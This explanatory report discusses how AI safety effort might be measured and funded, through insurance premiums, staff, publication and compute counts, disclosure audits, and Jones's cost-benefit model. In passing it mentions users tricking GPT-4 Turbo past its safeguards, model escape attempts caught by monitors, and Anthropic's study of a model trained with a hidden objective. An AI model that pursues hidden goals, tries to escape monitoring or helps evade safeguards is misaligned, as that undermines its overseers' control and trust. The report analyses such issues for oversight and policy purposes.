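Yu and colleagues show how an insurer might begin. They estimate the yearly legal cost if users trick GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, into reproducing copyrighted text. They assume 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% are attempts to get past the safeguards, and a failure rate of 0.6%. They also assume that one failure in 500 leads to a legal claim, with average damages of $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year. If damages were $2.9 million per claim instead, the cost would be about $1.25 million, so most of the premium could depend on a few very large claims about which insurers know little. The estimate also includes only the one failure in 500 that leads to a claim, so it leaves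 out any harm from the other 499.

Insurers already cover some ordinary AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering businesses cover for legal claims over mistakes by AI tools. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several other insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. The insurance on offer mostly concerns companies that use AI, so its prices are a poor measure of the risks of training an advanced model.

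Insurance premiums largely leave out catastrophic risk because policies limit what the insurer pays. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has an expected loss of only $50,000 a year, so its premium could leave out 99.95% of the total. In theory the developer would be liable for the rest, but it would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion. Premiums also can't account for harm for which no court would award damages, or a disaster that leaves nobody able to claim.

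Developers could lower their premiums by hiding incidents when they apply for cover. An insurer can respond by demanding an audit, or by refusing to pay claims if it later finds that the developer lied. The conditions insurers impose might therefore improve safety more than the premiums do.

### Costs, delays and blind spots

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, and a good version of any proposal could do better than its row suggests.

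| Proposal | Cost | Delay | Resistance to gaming | Coverage of rare, severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based tests | Moderate | Days to weeks | Moderate if the prompts are private | Weak, unless testers look for new failures |
| Incident and near-miss rates | High, because of monitoring | Months for some harms | Weak if developers count their own incidents | Weak before a disaster; near misses help |
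| Safety cases | High in expert time | Weeks to months | Weak without outside review | Potentially good, but hard to verify |
| Embedded evaluators and audits | High | Weeks to months | Good with free access and independent funding | Moderate to good, depending on access |
| Company scorecards | Low | Months between editions | Weak to moderate | Indirect |
| Insurance premiums | Moderate | About a year between renewals | Moderate | Poor above the policy limit |

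Safety cases and embedded evaluators work best for rare, severe harm because they can address events that haven't happened yet. They also depend most on the judgment and honesty of a few people. Incident data can provide a check if each safety case must include an incident rate predicted in advance. Suppose a developer claims that its models will try to escape no more than once in a million runs, and monitors record five attempts in the first million. If the claim were true and the attempts independent, the chance of seeing five or more would be only about 0.4%. The developer would then have to explain the difference or withdraw the case.

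## How much is spent on safety, and how could the right amount be set?

Outsiders mostly estimate how much AI developers spend on safety by measuring staff, publications or computing power. Each measure covers a different part of the work, and none gives a total in dollars. Economists have also tried to calculate how much society should spend, and their answers are far higher than what these measures suggest is spent now.

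### Staff, publications and computing power

When the developers declined to say how many people they employ on safety, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the research firm Glass.ai to find out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. In March 2026 it estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff in total, according to the column, which Mint carried. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up at most 3.4%.

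The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included some people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", as well as fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report flaws for a reward. But it could easily miss people whose public profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a better figure. Anthropic said Glass.ai's figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the real number because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. The count is also out of date, because Anthropic moved more than 119 people to safety work in late 2026.

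Headcount is a poor measure of results. According to the Mint column, about a dozen people in a company of around 4,000 did most of the protein-folding work that won Google DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and uses one of Google's Gemini models to classify each by its title as safety work or not. Safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

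This is weak evidence that Anthropic does less safety research than it used to. The count missed many posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and the author suggests that the company's product teams may have started to publish more. The sample is also small. The 86 posts over five years average about 17 a year, so if half of them are about safety, the margin of error for a single year is about 24 percentage points either way. The comparison between companies is just as weak, because developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models, which leaves most capability work out of the total.

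The best figures on computing power come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers one week in July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Of the part that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety.

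In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports this as 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources going to "safety monitoring". But the two figures are shares of different totals, so they aren't the ends of a range. Neither total includes the computing power that serves customers. If research and development used half of Anthropic's computing power, safety research would get about 3% of all the company's computing power.

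The 6% probably understates the effort spent on safety. Anthropic counted work that helps both safety and capability as capability, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a large model, so a big safety team may use little computing power. A single week may also not be typical, since one large training run could sharply reduce safety's share.

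OpenAI's best-known promise on safety spending was also for a share of computing power. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Within a year, according to Mint, both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got the promised amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as total computing power grew, because 20% of the 2023 total is only 2% of a total ten times as large.

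### Grants and public money

The published figures for outside funding are much smaller, though they cover different periods. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions $10 million for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, planned about $40 million of grants for technical safety research in early 2025. With Anthropic's $5 million programme for wellbeing evaluations, these come to about $75 million. The true total is certainly higher, since this list leaves out the British institute's running costs and many smaller funders.

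Much more money may be coming. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei lists a recent 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund among the choices that show Anthropic's commitment to its mission. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the offer price, a thousand times as much as the grants above. It is unclear how much of it will pay for AI safety.

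### Why spending is also a proxy

Spending measures the effort that goes into safety, but the amount of risk removed matters more. A developer can also raise its safety spending on paper by relabelling other work. Suppose it uses 6% of its research computing power for safety and 10% for training models to follow instructions, which makes them both safer and easier to sell. If it starts counting the instruction training as safety work, its reported safety share rises to 16% without any reduction in risk.

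In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a disclosure system that would make this harder. Each developer would log every job that runs on its chips, class each job as capability or non-capability work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work, and an outside auditor would check the results. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Dean and Larsen still expect some Goodharting, because staff can misclassify work or move it to outside computers without outright lying.

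Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend a strict definition. They expect companies to reframe their work to avoid the capability label, so they would rather misclassify some harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as something else. This suits their aim of slowing AI progress but is less suitable for a funder of safety work, because a developer would get no credit for research that makes a model both safer and more useful, and might do less of it.

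Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would also have to make sure that a developer has no hidden chips. Dean and Larsen think that thorough audits could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all a developer's computing power, the error could be larger than all the computing power Anthropic reports using for safety research. Such an audit could confirm a deep cut in capability research, but not a rise in safety research from 6% to 8%.

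Counts of staff and chips also leave out the cost of delay. In a passage quoted on thezvi, Amodei says that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If a six-week delay cost a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue 5% of its sales during those weeks, the company would lose about $390 million. That is slightly more than it would cost to employ all 373 people in the Glass.ai count for a year, at an assumed $1 million each.

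### Jones's estimate of the right amount

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford University economist Charles Jones applies ordinary cost-benefit analysis to this question. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies assign to a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

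In his model, a typical person has income *y* and spends *x* of it to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone at the end of a period, usually ten years. The person consumes the rest, and chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, *δ*(*x*) is the risk that remains after spending *x*, *V* is the value of life after the period and *β* discounts the future. At the best *x*, the last dollar would bring as much benefit if the person consumed it as it does by reducing the risk. Jones rearranges this condition into

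*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*

where *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *L* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With an *η* of 0.01, a risk of 1% and an *L* of 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share of income is also about 1.8%.

For a fuller answer, Jones needs to say how the risk responds to money. He assumes

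*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*)

where *δ*₀ is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is how well the money works. In his main case the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

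| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
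| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend on safety is lower than in the main case when the spending works poorly, because there is less reason to spend, and also when it works very well, because a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

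For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The counts above are rough, but they support him. At $1 million each, the 373 safety staff would cost about 0.1% of $310 billion, and even if real spending were fifty times as high, it would be only about 6%.

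### Objections to the model

The most serious weakness is that Jones assumes how well safety spending works, because nobody has measured it. In his model, it is worth spending something only if, approximately,

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

where *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is what people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Robinson's view that researchers don't yet know how to solve alignment is a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

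It would also be hard to use so much money well. At $1 million a person, $310 billion would pay for 310,000 safety workers a year, more than 800 times as many as Glass.ai found. The model allows for diminishing returns, but returns could diminish much faster than it assumes, at least until universities train more people.

The 8.1% average doesn't quite answer Jones's question either, because in each run the typical person knows how large the risk is and how well spending reduces it, and picks the best amount for those values. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing them, and the best choice may be higher or lower than the average across the 10 million runs.

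Estimates of the risk are mostly opinions that nobody can check against past extinctions. Jones's 1% is lower than the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question. If the starting risk is only 0.1%, optimal spending in his model is again zero. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the disease, but he accepts that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

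The model also assumes that society will build advanced AI, so it can't be used to decide whether to delay AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer is 33% for people who gain the same satisfaction from every doubling of their income, but 2% or less for people who care less about extra wealth once they are comfortable. If AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%. A delay that makes AI safer also postpones any cures AI would bring, so the harm from waiting depends heavily on what AI would do for medicine.

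### An example with one unknown

A simpler case shows how a misleading metric affects the decision. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $100 trillion, and spending *x* billion dollars on safety reduces that chance to

1% × e^(−*kx*)

where *k* is how well the money works. With no spending, the expected loss is $1,000 billion. The total cost to society, in billions of dollars, is the spending plus the expected loss:

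*x* + 1,000e^(−*kx*)

The cost is lowest when the last dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which means that 1,000*k*e^(−*kx*) = 1. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = ln(1,000*k*) / *k*

| How well the money works (*k*) | Best spending | Risk that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $12 billion | 0.002% | $14 billion |
| 0.05 | $78 billion | 0.02% | $98 billion |
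| 0.01 | $230 billion | 0.1% | $330 billion |
| 0.002 | $347 billion | 0.5% | $847 billion |
| 0.001 or less | Nothing | 1% | $1,000 billion |

Suppose a government judges its safety programme by a benchmark that mostly measures capability. The scores improve quickly, so the government believes that *k* is 0.05 when it is really 0.01. It spends $78 billion and thinks it has cut the risk to 0.02%, but the real risk is about 0.46%, 23 times as high. It has spent about a third of the right amount, and the total cost is $536 billion instead of $330 billion. It may also approve a more dangerous model because it thinks the first one is safe, and the formula leaves out that added cost.

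The opposite mistake costs less in this example. If the government believes that *k* is 0.01 when it is really 0.05, it spends $230 billion when $78 billion would have been enough, and people are safer than they think. After subtracting the value of the extra safety, this wastes about $132 billion, compared with $205 billion for the first mistake.

A metric that exaggerates how well safety work reduces risk can also cause overspending. If the true value of *k* is 0.0005, safety work barely helps, and the government's $78 billion prevents only $38 billion of expected loss. The optimal level of spending is highest, at about $368 billion, when *k* is about 0.0027. Exaggerating effectiveness therefore leads to too little spending if the true value is above 0.0027, but can lead to too much if it is well below.

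### When the developer bears only part of the loss

A developer that caused a $100 trillion disaster would bear only a fraction of the loss. If it bears a share *b* and cares only about its own costs, it will spend

*x* = ln(1,000*bk*) / *k*

With *k* at 0.05 and *b* at 10%, the developer spends $32 billion instead of $78 billion and leaves a risk of 0.2%, ten times what would be best for society. If it bears less than 2% of the loss, or $2 trillion in this example, it spends nothing. Anthropic was worth less than that at its offer price, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so even the prospect of losing the whole company would not justify any spending. Real developers have other reasons to spend, such as preventing smaller harms that would drive customers away, and their owners and staff presumably want to survive.

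Competition lowers spending further. Suppose every dollar the developer spends on safety also moves a dollar of profit to its rivals. The transfer costs society nothing, but safety now costs the developer twice as much, so its spending drops from $32 billion to $18 billion. Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

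Jones describes the situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. One of his suggestions is a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. If every developer paid the tax, none would fall behind its rivals by contributing. But the officials who hand out the money would still have to know which research reduces risk.

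### Paying to learn what works

Learning *k* before choosing how much to spend can be worth a great deal. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.01. Without more information, the best single amount to spend is about $162 billion, and the total cost averages $261 billion. If an experiment revealed *k* first, the government could spend $78 billion if it were 0.05 or $230 billion if it were 0.01, and the average cost would fall to $214 billion. The experiment is therefore worth up to $47 billion. One that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would still be worth about $18 billion.

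Researchers can't run an experiment on the risk of extinction, but they can measure whether money buys progress on parts of the problem. One method is to plant flaws in a model and see whether people can find them. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model and its training data.

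A funder could repeat this exercise with many planted flaws and different budgets. If testers find 40% of the flaws with $1 million, then under the exponential formula *k* is about 0.51 per million dollars, and they should find 64% with $2 million. If they find only 50% with $2 million, returns are diminishing faster than the formula predicts, and the estimates of how much to spend need to change. The result would still be a proxy, because real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Funders could check it by giving randomly chosen projects larger testing budgets and comparing their later incident rates with those of other projects.

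Experiments take time, and the danger may arrive before the results. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend on safety is 16.9% if the danger comes after five years, slightly higher than if it comes after ten. A government can start with spending that makes sense under every value of *k* it considers likely. In the example above, the first $78 billion is worth spending whether *k* is 0.05 or 0.01, so only the next $152 billion depends on the experiment. If *k* might be below 0.001, though, even the first dollar might not be worth spending.

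*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes a similar approach to AI that automates AI research. It recommends that governments first get a better view of what happens inside the companies and set thresholds for when automation is likely to become dangerous. If automation crossed a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Each measure is meant to cost little, or to bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, but a threshold based on a metric that overstates safety could still trigger the larger response too late.
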